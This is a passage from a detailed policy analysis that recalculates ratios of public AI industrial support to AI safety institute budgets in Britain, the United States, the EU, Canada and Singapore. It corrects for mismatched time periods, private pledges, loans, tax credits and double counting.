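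The Commission defended this treatment by arguing that neither the fund's regulation nor its method for calculating the multiplier contains a concept of "partially mobilised" investment. That may be legally correct, since the regulation allowed support for projects that could have gone ahead to a lesser extent without it. But the official multiplier therefore measures the size of the projects the fund took part in, and readers who assume the fund caused all of that investment will overestimate what the public money achieved.

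The European Court of Auditors' *European Fund for Strategic Investments* (2019) found that nearly a third of the infrastructure and innovation projects could have obtained finance without the fund, although on less favourable terms, but that the fund had also supported many projects that could not otherwise have taken place. The "nearly a third" is a share of the number of projects in one half of the scheme, so subtracting a third from the €372 billion would be a mistake.

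For the 2025 audit, auditors also questioned 31 banks and investment funds that had handled the money. Of the 19 that provided loans, 53% said the scheme had let them finance projects they would otherwise have had to refuse. Of the 12 that invested in shares, 92% said it had attracted additional investors. These answers are encouraging, but the sample was not statistically representative, and the banks and funds had benefited from the scheme. The Commission lacked the data to check afterwards whether the public money had caused more investment.

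For gigafactories, the size of the effect depends on how many data centres companies would have built in Europe without the tender. If they would have invested €12 billion of the €20 billion anyway, the programme would have added €8 billion of private investment, and each public euro would have attracted €0.80 instead of €2. If they would have invested the full €20 billion anyway, the public money would have attracted no additional private investment.

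There are reasons to expect some overlap. European data-centre companies already lease much of their new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to Open Future, and the tender lets global technology companies like these be large customers of the gigafactories. If one of them rents space in a gigafactory instead of another European data centre, total investment may hardly rise. But European start-ups and researchers may be too small or too risky as customers to support a €4 billion site without a public contract, so the public commitment could determine whether the site is built.

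As with the American chip credit, the public cost is the same whether or not the private investment would have happened anyway. That question matters for judging whether the public money was well spent and whether a minister can take credit for the investment. But even if public support prompted all of the investment, it is still private money, and an analyst should leave it out of a comparison of public budgets.

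### The European Chips Act

The European Chips Act shows how small the EU's own contribution to an announced total can be. The Commission announced at least €43 billion of policy-driven investment and expected private companies to provide a similar amount, for a total of at least €86 billion. According to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025), the Commission was responsible for only about 10% of the public funding.

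The Commission's share is roughly €4.3 billion, or 5% of the €86 billion total. The ratio of the total to all public money is 2, but its ratio to the Commission's share is 20. The second ratio makes the EU budget look ten times as effective, only because national governments pay most of the public cost.

The auditors also found that the Commission had only partial information on how much money the industry had received and used, and no mandate to coordinate national investments. Nobody at EU level could therefore say reliably how much of the €86 billion had been spent. A few large companies account for much of the planned investment, so one cancelled factory can noticeably reduce the total. The gigafactory programme has the same weakness because it will include at most seven projects.

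The EU budget pays for the AI Office, so a comparison with the office should leave out national subsidies unless it also counts national spending on AI safety. The same reasoning applies to state and federal money in the US.

### Applying the multiplier to both sides

Governments rarely claim that their safety institutes attract private investment, but the same reasoning could apply to them. DSIT (2025) estimates that each pound of public research and development money attracts an average of £2 in private research investment. The table below that estimate lists DSIT's research budgets, including £60 million a year for the AI Security Institute. If the average justifies adding private investment to the industrial figure, it also justifies adding it to the institute's.

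The British AI programme, without the institute, averages £440 million a year. Different treatments of private money give very different ratios:

| Treatment of private money | Industrial support | AI Security Institute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | £440m | £60m | 7.3 |
| £2 per public pound on both sides | £1,320m | £180m | 7.3 |
| £2 per public pound for industry only | £1,320m | £60m | 22 |
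| £2 for industry, £0.50 for the institute | £1,320m | £90m | 14.7 |

If each public pound attracts m pounds of private money, and that money is counted in both the industrial total and the safety institute budget, both figures grow by a factor of 1 + m and their ratio stays the same. Counting it only in the industrial total triples the British ratio without any change in public spending.

The true multipliers probably differ. DSIT's £2 is an average across fields as varied as space, medicine and weather forecasting, so it is a poor guide to any one programme. A fund that buys shares in start-ups can attract other investors who hope to make a profit, while an institute that tests AI models gives them nothing to invest in. The institute's findings might lead companies to spend more on making their models safe, but DSIT's estimate does not separate that effect from the rest.

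Private companies also contribute to safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic offered the British AI Biosecurity Lab credits worth, at face value, up to twice the government's £100 million, the same private-to-public ratio as in the gigafactory tender. Calling the lab a £300 million project would be as justified as the Commission's €30 billion figure, but the public cost would still be £100 million.

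## What a safety institute's figure contains and leaves out

Safety institutes' figures need the same scrutiny as industrial totals. Governments have described institute funding as yearly allocations, four-year and five-year totals, and set-up grants, and the American funding as partly a loan. Some of the money pays for work that has little to do with safety. Institutes also use computers, staff and AI models that other organisations pay for.

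### A flat budget in Britain

The British institute has the clearest figures: £66 million for 2025–26, then £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30. DSIT writes in a footnote that the money covers planned activity to "maintain current operations", so the £240 million total for those four years does not include expansion. DSIT does not explain how the institute will maintain operations on £6 million a year less, though the 2025–26 budget may have included one-off costs.

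The cash amount stays the same while prices rise. If B is the cash budget, i the yearly inflation rate and k the number of years that have passed, the budget is worth B/(1+i)^k in the prices of the starting year. Here are the institute's budgets in 2025–26 prices:

| Financial year | Cash budget | Value at 2% inflation | Value at 4% inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | £66m | £66.0m | £66.0m |
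| 2026–27 | £60m | £58.8m | £57.7m |
| 2027–28 | £60m | £57.7m | £55.5m |
| 2028–29 | £60m | £56.5m | £53.3m |
| 2029–30 | £60m | £55.4m | £51.3m |

By 2029–30 the institute could buy 16% less than in 2025–26 if inflation were 2%, and 22% less if it were 4%. Matching the purchasing power of the original £66 million each year would take about £277 million over the four years at 2% inflation, £37 million more than the £240 million, or £291 million at 4%, £51 million more. The institute's costs may rise faster than general prices because it competes with AI companies for researchers.

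Most of the other research bodies in DSIT's plans get increases. Between 2026–27 and 2029–30, the budget grows by 8% for UKRI, the research funder, 7% for the National Academies and 6% for the UK Space Agency. At 2% inflation, prices would rise by about 6% over those three years, so these budgets would at least keep up. The institute is the only one of the nine organisations and programmes in the table whose cash budget is exactly the same every year.

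The AI Security Institute advertises "£66m in funding per financial year". That was right for 2025–26, but at that rate the institute would receive £264 million over the four years to 2029–30, £24 million more than DSIT planned.

### The extra £120 million

HM Treasury added £120 million in October 2026 but did not say over what period, so it is hard to say how much this changes the picture. Press coverage also gives the sum without a period, both in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026), two days before the Budget, and in *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026), on Budget day.

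Other items in the same package have a stated funding period. The AI Economics Institute, for example, receives £23 million over three years, and research on how AI will change jobs receives £10 million a year. Readers could easily assume that the £120 million is also a three-year or yearly sum, but they would have no evidence for either.

Keeping the institute's purchasing power at its 2025–26 level for all four years would take between £37 million and £51 million of the £120 million, at the inflation rates used above. The remaining £69 million to £83 million would pay for growth. That is still a large increase for an organisation of this size, but it is well below the 50% found by dividing £120 million by £240 million.

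The new money may also have to cover new duties. Twelve days before the package, the government announced that the institute was working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) adds that the institute was already evaluating the latest generation of models.

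Later plans could change the total again. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) refers to a forthcoming 10 Year Plan and another spending review. Until the government publishes a yearly breakdown, the safest way to present the institute's budget is as a planned £60 million a year, plus £120 million over an unstated period.

### The American centre, stage by stage

The American institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave it a new mandate with more emphasis on national security and foreign AI.

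Its figures come from several stages of the budget process:

| Sum | What it is | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10m | Appropriation, within $55m for AI work at NIST | Fiscal 2026 |
| $10m | Loan from the Technology Modernization Fund | Fiscal 2025 and 2026 |
| About $15m | The appropriation plus half the loan | Fiscal 2026 |
| $27m | President's request to Congress | Fiscal 2027 |
| $20m or $100m a year | Authorisations proposed in bills | Future years |

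The Technology Modernization Fund lends federal agencies money for technology projects. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, assigns half of the centre's loan to each year, which gives an operating budget of about $15 million for 2026. This is a reasonable estimate of what the centre can spend, but it isn't the amount Congress provided for that year. If the centre later repays the loan from its appropriations, an analyst who counts both will count some dollars twice.

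The $10 million is an "up to" figure, so NIST could give the centre less. NIST could also add money from the account that funds its six laboratories. That account is about $1.1 billion, and IFP estimates that the agency's leaders have considerable discretion over roughly 70% of it. Moving 1% of that 70% would give the centre another $7.7 million, which is half its current budget.

The $55 million appropriation covers all of NIST's AI work. The centre's share is at most 18%, so the full amount is too large to use as the American safety figure.

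The $27 million request consists of an $11 million base and a $16 million expansion. The expansion would pay for rapid testing of the most advanced models, evaluations of Chinese models, and assessments of AI progress in the US and abroad. The request is 170% more than the 2026 appropriation, but only 80% more than the centre actually had available to spend.

American fiscal years begin in October, so fiscal 2027 started on 1 October 2026. The loan covers only 2025 and 2026. Assuming that none of it is left over, the centre needs a larger appropriation just to stay where it was:

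| Appropriation for fiscal 2027 | Change from about $15m |
|---|---|
| $10m, as in 2026 | −33% |
| $11m, the base without the expansion | −27% |
| $27m, the full request | +80% |

Congress often begins a fiscal year with a continuing resolution, a temporary law that generally keeps agencies' funding at about the previous year's level. Keeping this centre at the previous year's appropriation would amount to a cut of a third, although the budget tables would show no change.

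The authorisation bills matter least for comparing current spending, even though the larger sum, $100 million a year, is ten times the 2026 appropriation.

### Comparing the two institutes

The Star's May 2026 report *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* shows how easily these figures get mixed up. It lists £360 million of government money (about $480 million) for the British institute and about $10 million "this year" for the American centre, which would make the British institute 48 times as well funded.

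The £360 million must cover several years. DSIT's allocations from 2025–26 to 2029–30 add up to £306 million, so the newspaper's figure may also include the institute's first two years. It cannot include the extra £120 million, even though £240 million and £120 million happen to add up to £360 million, because the Treasury announced the extra money five months later.

At the newspaper's exchange rate, the British institute's £60 million for 2026–27 is worth $80 million. That is 8 times the American appropriation and just over 5 times the $15 million total that includes the loan. The newspaper was right that the British institute is much better funded, but it compared a multi-year total with one year's appropriation, which made the difference six to nine times too large.

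### Canada, the EU and Singapore

Canada's C$50 million for 2024 to 2029 averages C$10 million a year. That average probably overstates spending in the first year or two, because a new organisation usually spends less while it recruits and more later.

The EU AI Office's initial €46.5 million, which has no stated period, pays for enforcement and other work as well as AI safety. The AI safety unit has just over 40 of the office's 140 staff, so a proportional share of the money would be about €13 million. This estimate is rough, since testing AI models may need more computing and outside contracts than other work, but it is closer to the cost of a safety institute than the full €46.5 million.

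Singapore's S$50 million grant also has no stated period. It dates from 2022, a year before the British and American governments founded their institutes, so some of it probably paid for research with other aims. Because the grant would average S$10 million a year over five years but S$5 million over ten, it is better to report the total and leave the yearly figure blank.

### Computing time

Safety institutes test AI models on expensive computers, which they do not always have to buy. The AI Security Institute says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing in the AI Research Resource and the national supercomputer programme. That sum is 25 times its annual budget, but the institute shares the machines and does not own them.

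Any estimate of this access's value depends on how much of the capacity the institute uses. Equipment worth £1.5 billion with a five-year life costs about £337 million a year at 4% interest. If the institute used 1% of the capacity, its share would be worth about £3.4 million a year. At 5%, it would be worth nearly £17 million, more than a quarter of the institute's cash budget. Priority only puts the institute ahead in the queue, so it doesn't show which percentage is closer to actual use.

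Much of the institute's computing capacity may not exist yet, because the Edinburgh supercomputer is not expected to enter service until 2028.

The cost of these computers is already in the industrial total. If an analyst credits the institute with £15 million of computing a year, the same amount has to be subtracted from the industrial side. In the British comparison, the industrial figure falls from £440 million to £425 million, the institute's rises from £60 million to £75 million, and the ratio falls from 7.3 to 5.7.

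### Access to models and borrowed staff

An institute can test a model before release only if the developer provides it. The Star reports that the British institute was the only government organisation outside the US to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely.

Access to unreleased models has no market price, because companies do not normally sell them. It may be worth more to an institute than several million pounds of extra budget, since without it staff could examine a new model only after the public had it. The access depends on the continued cooperation of the companies whose products the institute tests. An analyst should therefore describe it in words instead of inventing a sum for it.

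Borrowed staff are easier to value. Under an arrangement called a non-reimbursable detail, one American agency lends a worker to another and keeps paying the salary. IFP lists this as one way to enlarge the American centre temporarily. It estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. Ten borrowed specialists would therefore be worth $3.5 million a year, nearly a quarter of the centre's $15 million, but their cost would appear in other agencies' budgets.

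The centre may share larger projects too. IFP expects it to develop some tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, which have specialists in those fields. The centre could also sell evaluations to other agencies. That would raise its spending but not the government's total, because the buyers would pay from their existing budgets.

### Credits for the biosecurity lab

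OpenAI and Anthropic's support for the AI Biosecurity Lab, worth up to £200 million, does not go to the AI Security Institute. Because the Treasury announced the lab and the institute's £120 million together, a reader could add the two amounts and wrongly conclude that the institute had gained £320 million.

EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) lists OpenAI's and Anthropic's contributions separately. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to relevant models. Anthropic's contribution, worth up to £100 million, includes credits, model access and technical support.

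The government does combine these promises with its own money in a single figure. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes the lab as having up to £300 million of "government funding and company commitments".

The value of the credits depends on what the lab would have done without them. Suppose a company gives the lab credits for model use that it normally sells for £100 million and that costs it £40 million to provide. If the lab would have bought all of it anyway, the credits save the lab £100 million. If the lab would have bought only half, they save it £50 million and provide extra use that it values at less than the full price. The company spends £40 million providing the service and loses any sales it would otherwise have made to the lab.

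The institute has received some outside money. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, which the institute runs to fund research on keeping advanced AI systems under control. Together with support from Microsoft and others, this brought the project's funding to more than £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Adding the whole £27 million to the institute's £60 million would include private money and double-count any contribution from the institute's own budget.

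### Standards, trade and growth

The American centre's budget pays for some work that few people would call AI safety. The Trump administration wants the centre to represent American interests in international standards bodies and help American companies succeed. The centre also tracks how far Chinese developers are behind American ones.

Some work serves both safety and industrial aims. Testing a Chinese model for hidden weaknesses protects its users and can also help American companies compete. A technical standard can make AI systems safer while favouring the companies whose methods it adopts. Officials have not published how the $15 million is divided between these aims. If two-thirds of the money paid for safety work, the comparable figure would be $10 million.

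The loan also had a mixed purpose. IFP quotes its terms, which cover testing models and their safeguards but also the "effective adoption of AI across the federal government". IFP includes the whole loan in the centre's budget because most of the work matches the centre's present tasks. That is reasonable as a measure of the centre's resources but more generous as a measure of safety spending.

Britain's AI Security Institute opened a £5 million Challenge Fund for outside researchers in March 2025. The fund belongs on the safety side because its grants were for research on preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure. British officials often justify safety work by its economic benefits, and the government promised that this work would increase public confidence in AI, encourage businesses to adopt it and boost growth. But it is better to classify money by the work it pays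 for than by the reasons ministers give for it.

The Challenge Fund also shows that an institute does not spend its whole budget on its own staff. The AI Security Institute employs more than 100 technical staff and reports that it can mobilise more than £15 million in grants. Dividing £60 million by the number of employees would therefore overstate the cost of each one.

### Safety work outside the institutes

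A government can expand its safety work without giving its institute any more money. The October 2026 package and the Budget that followed include several programmes close to the institute's field. Koopman lists the new National Agentic Security Unit and the money for public services, and HM Treasury had already announced the others:

| Programme | Amount | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120m | Testing models, research and standards |
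| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | Detecting and stopping AI agents that escape their controls |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | Detecting biological threats and developing treatments |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | Using AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | Using AI to defend against cyberattacks |
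| Cyber security in public services | £24m | Protecting hospitals, schools and local authorities |

Together these come to £479 million, of which the institute receives a quarter. A narrow definition of AI safety would include only the institute and the agentic unit, at £160 million, while a broad one would include the full amount, three times as much.

The narrow definition better matches the institutes in other countries. The cyber and biosecurity programmes defend the public against dangers that existed long before modern AI, although AI is making some of them worse. They also use AI as a tool, which brings them close to industrial policy. The National Cyber Shield includes a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and cyber security companies, which an analyst could reasonably count as support for the industry.

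A comparison that uses the broad definition for Britain should use it for other countries too. The American equivalent would include AI-related work at the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security and in the intelligence agencies, some of which is secret. That is a good reason to compare institutes with institutes and list other safety programmes separately.

### Budgets and actual spending

The British figures are plans, and DSIT warns that they "will not necessarily reconcile to outturn data" at the end of each year. Its managers can carry money into a later year or move it from a programme that underspends to another. If the institute could not fill its vacancies and spent only £54 million of its £60 million in one year, it might keep the other £6 million for the next year or lose it.

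The institute's spending is harder to check than an independent agency's. Civil Service World describes the institute as a directorate, or division, of DSIT, and a directorate's spending normally forms part of its department's accounts. If the institute moves to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, its money will move too, and its line will disappear from DSIT's tables even if its funding isn't cut. A comparison over time would then have to use the new department's figures for the years after the move.

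Grants add another delay because an institute may pay a university in instalments over several years. Its budget for one year can therefore include money that researchers will receive later. Salaries are paid monthly, so an institute that gives more of its money to outside researchers will tend to have a wider gap between what it has committed and what it has paid out.

These differences are small compared with the delays in industrial spending, such as those in the CHIPS Act's factory grants. Spending £54 million instead of £60 million would raise the British ratio from 7.3 to 8.1 if industrial spending stayed at its £440 million average.

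## The comparisons recalculated, country by country

A like-for-like ratio divides the yearly public cost of industrial support by yearly safety funding. If a_j is the yearly public cost of one component of an industrial programme, w_j the share of that component that counts as support for AI, and S the yearly safety funding, then

R = (Σ w_j · a_j) / S

For a grant, the yearly cost is the public money divided by the number of years it covers. For a loan, it is the interest the borrower saves each year, and for a tax credit, it is the finance ministry's forecast for that year. The industrial total and the safety institute budget have to be at the same stage of commitment.

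Suppose a government announces a €3 billion programme, and a third of the money is public grants paid over five years. Those grants cost €200 million a year. The government also makes a loan that saves the borrower €40 million a year and expects to forgo €60 million this year through a tax credit. The total for this year is €300 million, or 30 times the budget of a safety institute that receives €10 million. If only half of the tax credit supports AI, the total falls to €270 million and the ratio to 27.

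A small error in the safety figure changes the ratio far more than an error of the same size in the industrial figure. At a ratio of 7, a £1 million error in the institute's budget has about the same effect as a £7 million error in the industrial figure, and at a ratio of 700, about the same effect as a £700 million error.

### United Kingdom

Dividing the £2 billion AI programme by the institute's £60 million a year gives 33 to 1. The programme and DSIT's £240 million for the institute cover the same four years, so dividing one total by the other gives a fairer ratio of 8.3 to 1. Excluding the institute's funding from the £2 billion leaves £1.76 billion and a ratio of 7.3 to 1.

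If a total T includes the institute's budget S, subtracting S lowers the ratio by exactly one, because (T − S)/S = T/S − 1. The change is noticeable at 8 to 1 but trivial at 800 to 1.

In October 2026 HM Treasury added £120 million for the institute and £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund. If all the money arrives within the same four years, industrial support comes to £1.82 billion and safety funding to £360 million, a ratio of 5.1. The missing dates make little difference as long as the two sums follow the same schedule. If half of each arrived after March 2030, the ratio would be about 6.

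The October package contained other industrial money. EconoTimes puts the package's itemised allocations at £621 million in total, of which £415 million is for four security programmes. The remaining £206 million includes the £60 million for the fund and probably new chip-design work in Edinburgh, but also research on how AI will affect jobs. Counting all £206 million as industrial support raises the ratio from 5.1 to 5.5.

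Security programmes receive two-thirds of the money EconoTimes itemised, although Koopman's headline describes the Budget as a £700 million bet on AI "to boost British tech firms". The non-security money in that package is only 1.7 times the institute's £120 million, so the October additions narrowed the gap.

The low estimate depends on the government's shares in AI companies. Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, said in *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit* that the Sovereign AI Unit had made three equity investments and given computing support to six companies. If the unit spent all its money on shares at a fair price, the subsidy would be zero. If the government got back only its original investment after ten years, and private investors would have required a return of 12% a year, the subsidy would be about 68% of the money.

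The high estimate also includes the Edinburgh supercomputer and the £1.6 billion that UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) has committed to AI over four years, according to UKPOL, an archive of British political documents. Some of the UKRI money pays for work on DSIT's behalf, so it probably overlaps with the £2 billion programme. The ratio of 12 below is therefore an upper limit for this set of programmes.

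| Treatment, including the October additions | Industrial support | Safety funding | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI money at zero cost | £1,260m | £360m | 3.5 |
| Sovereign AI money at 68% of face value | £1,640m | £360m | 4.6 |
| Sovereign AI money at face value | £1,820m | £360m | 5.1 |
| All £206m of non-security additions | £1,966m | £360m | 5.5 |
| The same, plus the Edinburgh supercomputer | £2,716m | £360m | 7.5 |
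| The same, plus UKRI's £1.6bn in full | £4,316m | £360m | 12.0 |

The table leaves out the £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan because its £750 million for a supercomputer may be the same money as the Edinburgh funding. Adding the whole plan would raise the upper limit from 12 to 15.

Moving £15 million a year of shared computing from the industrial side to the institute's lowers the central estimate from 5.1 to 4.2.

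Comparing different periods can also make safety look better funded than industry. In 2026–27, DSIT set aside £49.8 million for Sovereign AI's shares, loans and guarantees, while the institute receives £60 million, 1.2 times as much. Setting the £49.8 million against the institute's four-year total of £240 million wrongly suggests that the government spends nearly five times as much on safety as on backing AI companies. Counting the rest of the AI programme puts industrial funding well ahead.

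### Canada and Singapore

Canada's 2024 package of C$2.4 billion is 240 times its safety institute's average annual budget of C$10 million. The institute's full budget is C$50 million over five years. If the package covers the same five years, the ratio is 48, or 47 after subtracting the institute's budget from the package.

The Canadian result depends on how quickly the government spends the other C$2.35 billion. Yearly spending would be 78 times the institute's yearly average if the money were spread over three years, and 34 times if it were spread over seven. Some of the package helps workers whose jobs AI affects, and excluding that money would lower the ratio.

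Singapore's AI plan is worth more than S$1 billion over five years, and the government gave its AI safety institute a S$50 million grant with no stated period. Dividing the totals gives a ratio of 20 to 1. The annual ratio is the same if the grant also covers five years, but it doubles to 40 to 1 if the grant covers ten. Annualising narrows the gap only if the grant covers less than five years.

### European Union

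The European calculation starts with the AI Office's yearly budget, which is hard to establish. In 2024 the European Commission planned to hire about 100 people for the office and pay for it by moving money within the Digital Europe programme. Kroet (2024) reports in *Commission’s staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals* that the plan raised questions among member states. The initial budget was €46.5 million, or €9.3 million a year if it covered five years.

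The office now has more than 140 staff, according to Agence Europe. Spread over five years, the €46.5 million comes to €9.3 million a year, or about €66,000 per person to cover pay, pensions, offices, computing and outside contracts. That seems too little, so either the €46.5 million covers fewer than five years or other budgets pay some of the costs.

A rough alternative is to assume that each employee costs €150,000 a year, including overheads, which puts the office's budget at €21 million. That figure per employee may be too low, since IFP uses about $350,000 for a technical employee at the American centre. At €250,000 per person, all the European ratios below would be 40% lower.

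The office may also have grown. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office had just over 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35. With 160 staff at €150,000 each, it would cost €24 million a year.

Using €21 million throughout, the ratio falls as follows:

| Step | Industrial figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| InvestAI as announced | €200bn | about 9,500 |
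| Without private pledges | €50bn | about 2,400 |
| Only secured EU money for gigafactories | €1bn | 48 |
| Spread over five years | €200m a year | 9.5 |

Removing the private pledges divides the ratio by 4, and averaging the payments over their five years divides it by another 5. Removing unsecured money has the largest effect, reducing the ratio by a factor of 50. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the EU's only firm commitment at around €1 billion. The calculation leaves out matching national money because the AI Office is an EU body.

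The third step may remove too much. The Commission gave no breakdown for €30 billion of the €50 billion, and some of that could be real spending on other AI projects. EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), a slide deck for potential bidders, lists €2.6 billion of investment in the smaller AI factories. If the EU pays half and the equipment lasts five years, this investment adds €260 million a year and raises the ratio from 9.5 to 22.

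The same slides list €4.1 billion of EU money for everything EuroHPC JU does, including ordinary supercomputers and quantum machines. Over the seven years of the EU's current budget, that is about €586 million a year, or 28 times the assumed cost of the AI Office. The €4.1 billion probably already includes the gigafactories' first €1 billion, so adding the two could count that money twice.

The choice of time period makes a smaller difference. The planned contract with each gigafactory lasts 78 months, enough for 18 months of construction and five years of service. Dividing the €1 billion by six and a half years gives an average of €154 million a year over the whole contract and a ratio of 7.3. Dividing by five years is better for measuring the yearly cost of the computing time.

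Neither horizon describes payments in 2026. Without early payments, the gigafactory ratio for that year is zero when measured by money actually spent. The contract values are also maximums, so the EU could buy less.

If the next EU budget provides the other €4 billion for gigafactories, the ratio will rise. Spread over the 78-month contract, the full €5 billion would cost about €770 million a year, or 37 times the AI Office's assumed budget. According to the slides, some purchases can continue for two years after the contract ends. Spread over that longer period, the cost would be about €590 million a year, or 28 times the assumed budget.

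National commitments may become firm sooner, because EuroHPC JU planned to make them binding six weeks before each bid deadline. If the final tender kept that rule, member states' commitments to the four smaller gigafactories will become binding on 24 December 2026. Including them would double the industrial side of the comparison, but the analyst would then also have to count those states' AI safety spending.

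Much of the EU's money for computing and AI oversight comes from the same source. According to the Commission's financial statement for an expansion of EuroHPC JU, reproduced by EU Monitor, the extra money would not raise planned EU spending because the Commission would pool it from existing programmes. These include Digital Europe, which also paid for the AI Office. Moving €10 million a year from gigafactories to the office would reduce the ratio from 9.5 to 6.1.

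Counting only the AI safety unit widens the gap again. Its 40 staff would cost €6 million a year at €150,000 each. The secured gigafactory money is 33 times that amount, and EuroHPC JU's full yearly budget is 98 times as large.

### United States

The CHIPS Act's $39 billion for semiconductor factories is 3,900 times the $10 million appropriation for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both figures are appropriations, but the CHIPS Act figure covers payments over more than eleven years, while CAISI's covers a single year. The CHIPS Act's yearly average of about $3.5 billion is about 350 times CAISI's appropriation.

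| Step | Industrial support | Safety funding | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole factory appropriation | $39bn | $10m | 3,900 |
| Spread over eleven years | $3.5bn a year | $10m | 350 |
| Tax credit for fiscal 2026 added | $7.6bn a year | $10m | 760 |
| CAISI's technology loan added | $7.6bn a year | $15m | 510 |
| One-fifth of chip support counted as AI | $1.5bn a year | $15m | 100 |

The tax credit more than doubles the annualised ratio, but the CHIPS Act's loans barely change it. The loans' fair-value cost is roughly $130 million and may be five times that, which comes to between $12 million and $58 million a year over the same eleven years. This adds between 1 and 6 to a ratio of 760.

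Treating Intel's $5.7 billion of unpaid grants as a share purchase has a larger effect. It removes about $0.5 billion a year from the industrial side and lowers the ratio from 760 to about 710.

CAISI's loan affects the ratio much more than the loans to chipmakers do, because CAISI's budget is so small. Adding $5 million to the safety side reduces the ratio as much as removing $2.5 billion a year of industrial support. However, the resulting ratio of 510 mixes an appropriation with a loan.

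The gap is likely to widen in fiscal 2027, because the Treasury expects the tax credit to cost $9.5 billion. Together with the yearly share of the factory grants, that makes about $13 billion:

| CAISI budget | Ratio in fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|
| $10m, the 2026 appropriation | 1,300 |
| $27m, the president's request | 480 |
| $84m, IFP's estimate of what the centre needs | 155 |

IFP based its $84 million figure on the tasks in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, staffing at similar institutes and conversations with testing organisations. Even that much larger budget would leave a wide gap. The president's request would raise CAISI's appropriation by 170%, but the tax credit would also grow, so the ratio would fall by only 37% from its 2026 level.

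The ratio of actual payments to an institute's budget changed greatly over time. In the first year and a half, payments were at most about $130 million a year, or 13 times a $10 million institute budget. In the nine months to April 2026, they ran at a yearly rate of about $9.5 billion, or 950 times that budget. Excluding the money that became Intel shares, the rate was about $1.9 billion, or about 190 times that budget.

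Whether chip factories belong in the comparison is debatable, since many of their chips have nothing to do with AI. The table assumes that one-fifth of the chip support is for AI, but no official figure supports that share or any other. With CAISI's budget at $15 million, each additional tenth of the chip support attributed to AI adds about 51 to the ratio.

Still, the American ratio would match Britain's central estimate of 5.1 only if AI accounted for about 1% of the chip support. That seems much too low for a programme that American officials justify partly by the need for advanced AI chips. The exact American ratio is uncertain, but it would probably remain higher than Britain's even if many of the factories were not counted as AI projects.

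### Comparing the same activities

The ratios for different countries partly reflect different kinds of spending. The American figure mainly covers chip factories, while the British one covers computing, investments in companies and training. Counting only public spending on AI research gives a closer match.

UKRI's £1.6 billion averages £400 million a year, or 6.7 times the institute's planned £60 million. American federal spending on AI research and development was about $3 billion a year in September 2024, or 300 times the safety institute's $10 million. The American ratio is 45 times the British one, even with chip factories excluded. The comparison is imperfect because UKRI funds more AI research from other parts of its budget and the American figure is two years older.

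Counting all federal AI contracts and grants, about $5.9 billion in 2024, raises the American ratio to 590. Many of these contracts buy AI for government use, so the total reflects government demand for AI as well as support for its development.

The widest European measure reverses almost all the earlier reductions. Open Future's *Private Investors are Steering Europe’s AI Race* uses OECD estimates to put yearly spending on AI deployment in the EU at €224 billion, of which about €64 billion is public. That is more than 3,000 times the assumed cost of the AI Office. The €64 billion is already yearly and entirely public, so annualising it or removing private pledges would not reduce it.

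But much of the €64 billion comes from national governments, and adopting AI in public services is a different activity from helping companies build it. The OECD figures are also for 2023, before the AI Office existed. The comparison shows how much a result can change depending on what is counted, but it is a poor estimate of support for the AI industry.

Wider programmes in Britain raise a similar difficulty. The British Business Bank is to receive almost £3 billion more to help companies start and grow, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, but most of these companies need not work on AI. Reeves announced that the bank would put £150 million into a technology fund that backs AI hardware firms. Adding only that investment raises the central British ratio from 5.1 to 5.5, but the full £3 billion would raise it to 13.

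Changing what counts as safety can move the ratio just as far. If the British figure includes all £479 million of the security programmes from October, instead of only the institute's £120 million, safety funding rises to £719 million and the ratio falls to 2.5. The institute alone is a closer match for CAISI and the AI Office.

A narrower definition of safety spending raises the US ratio. IFP's costing of a fully equipped CAISI assigns $38.3 million, or 74% of the $52 million it divides by task, to developing and running tests, monitoring AI and writing standards. If the same share applied to the centre's current $15 million budget, the safety figure would be about $11 million and the ratio about 690 instead of 510. CAISI may divide its much smaller budget differently.

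### First ratios and final ranges

| Government | First ratio | Main adjustments | Final range |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 33 | Same four years: 8.3. Institute removed from total: 7.3. October additions: 5.1. | 3.5 to 12 |
| Canada | 240 | Same five years: 48. Institute removed from total: 47. Other industrial horizons: 34 to 78. | 34 to 78 |
| Singapore | 20 | Safety grant spread over five to ten years: 20 to 40. | 20 to 40 |
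| EU | about 9,500 | Private pledges removed: 2,400. Unsecured money removed: 48. Five years of payments: 9.5. Wider computing budget and narrower safety unit: up to 98. | about 10 to 98 |
| US | 3,900 | Eleven years of payments: 350. Tax credit: 760. CAISI loan: 510. One-fifth of chip support: 100. | 100 to 760 |
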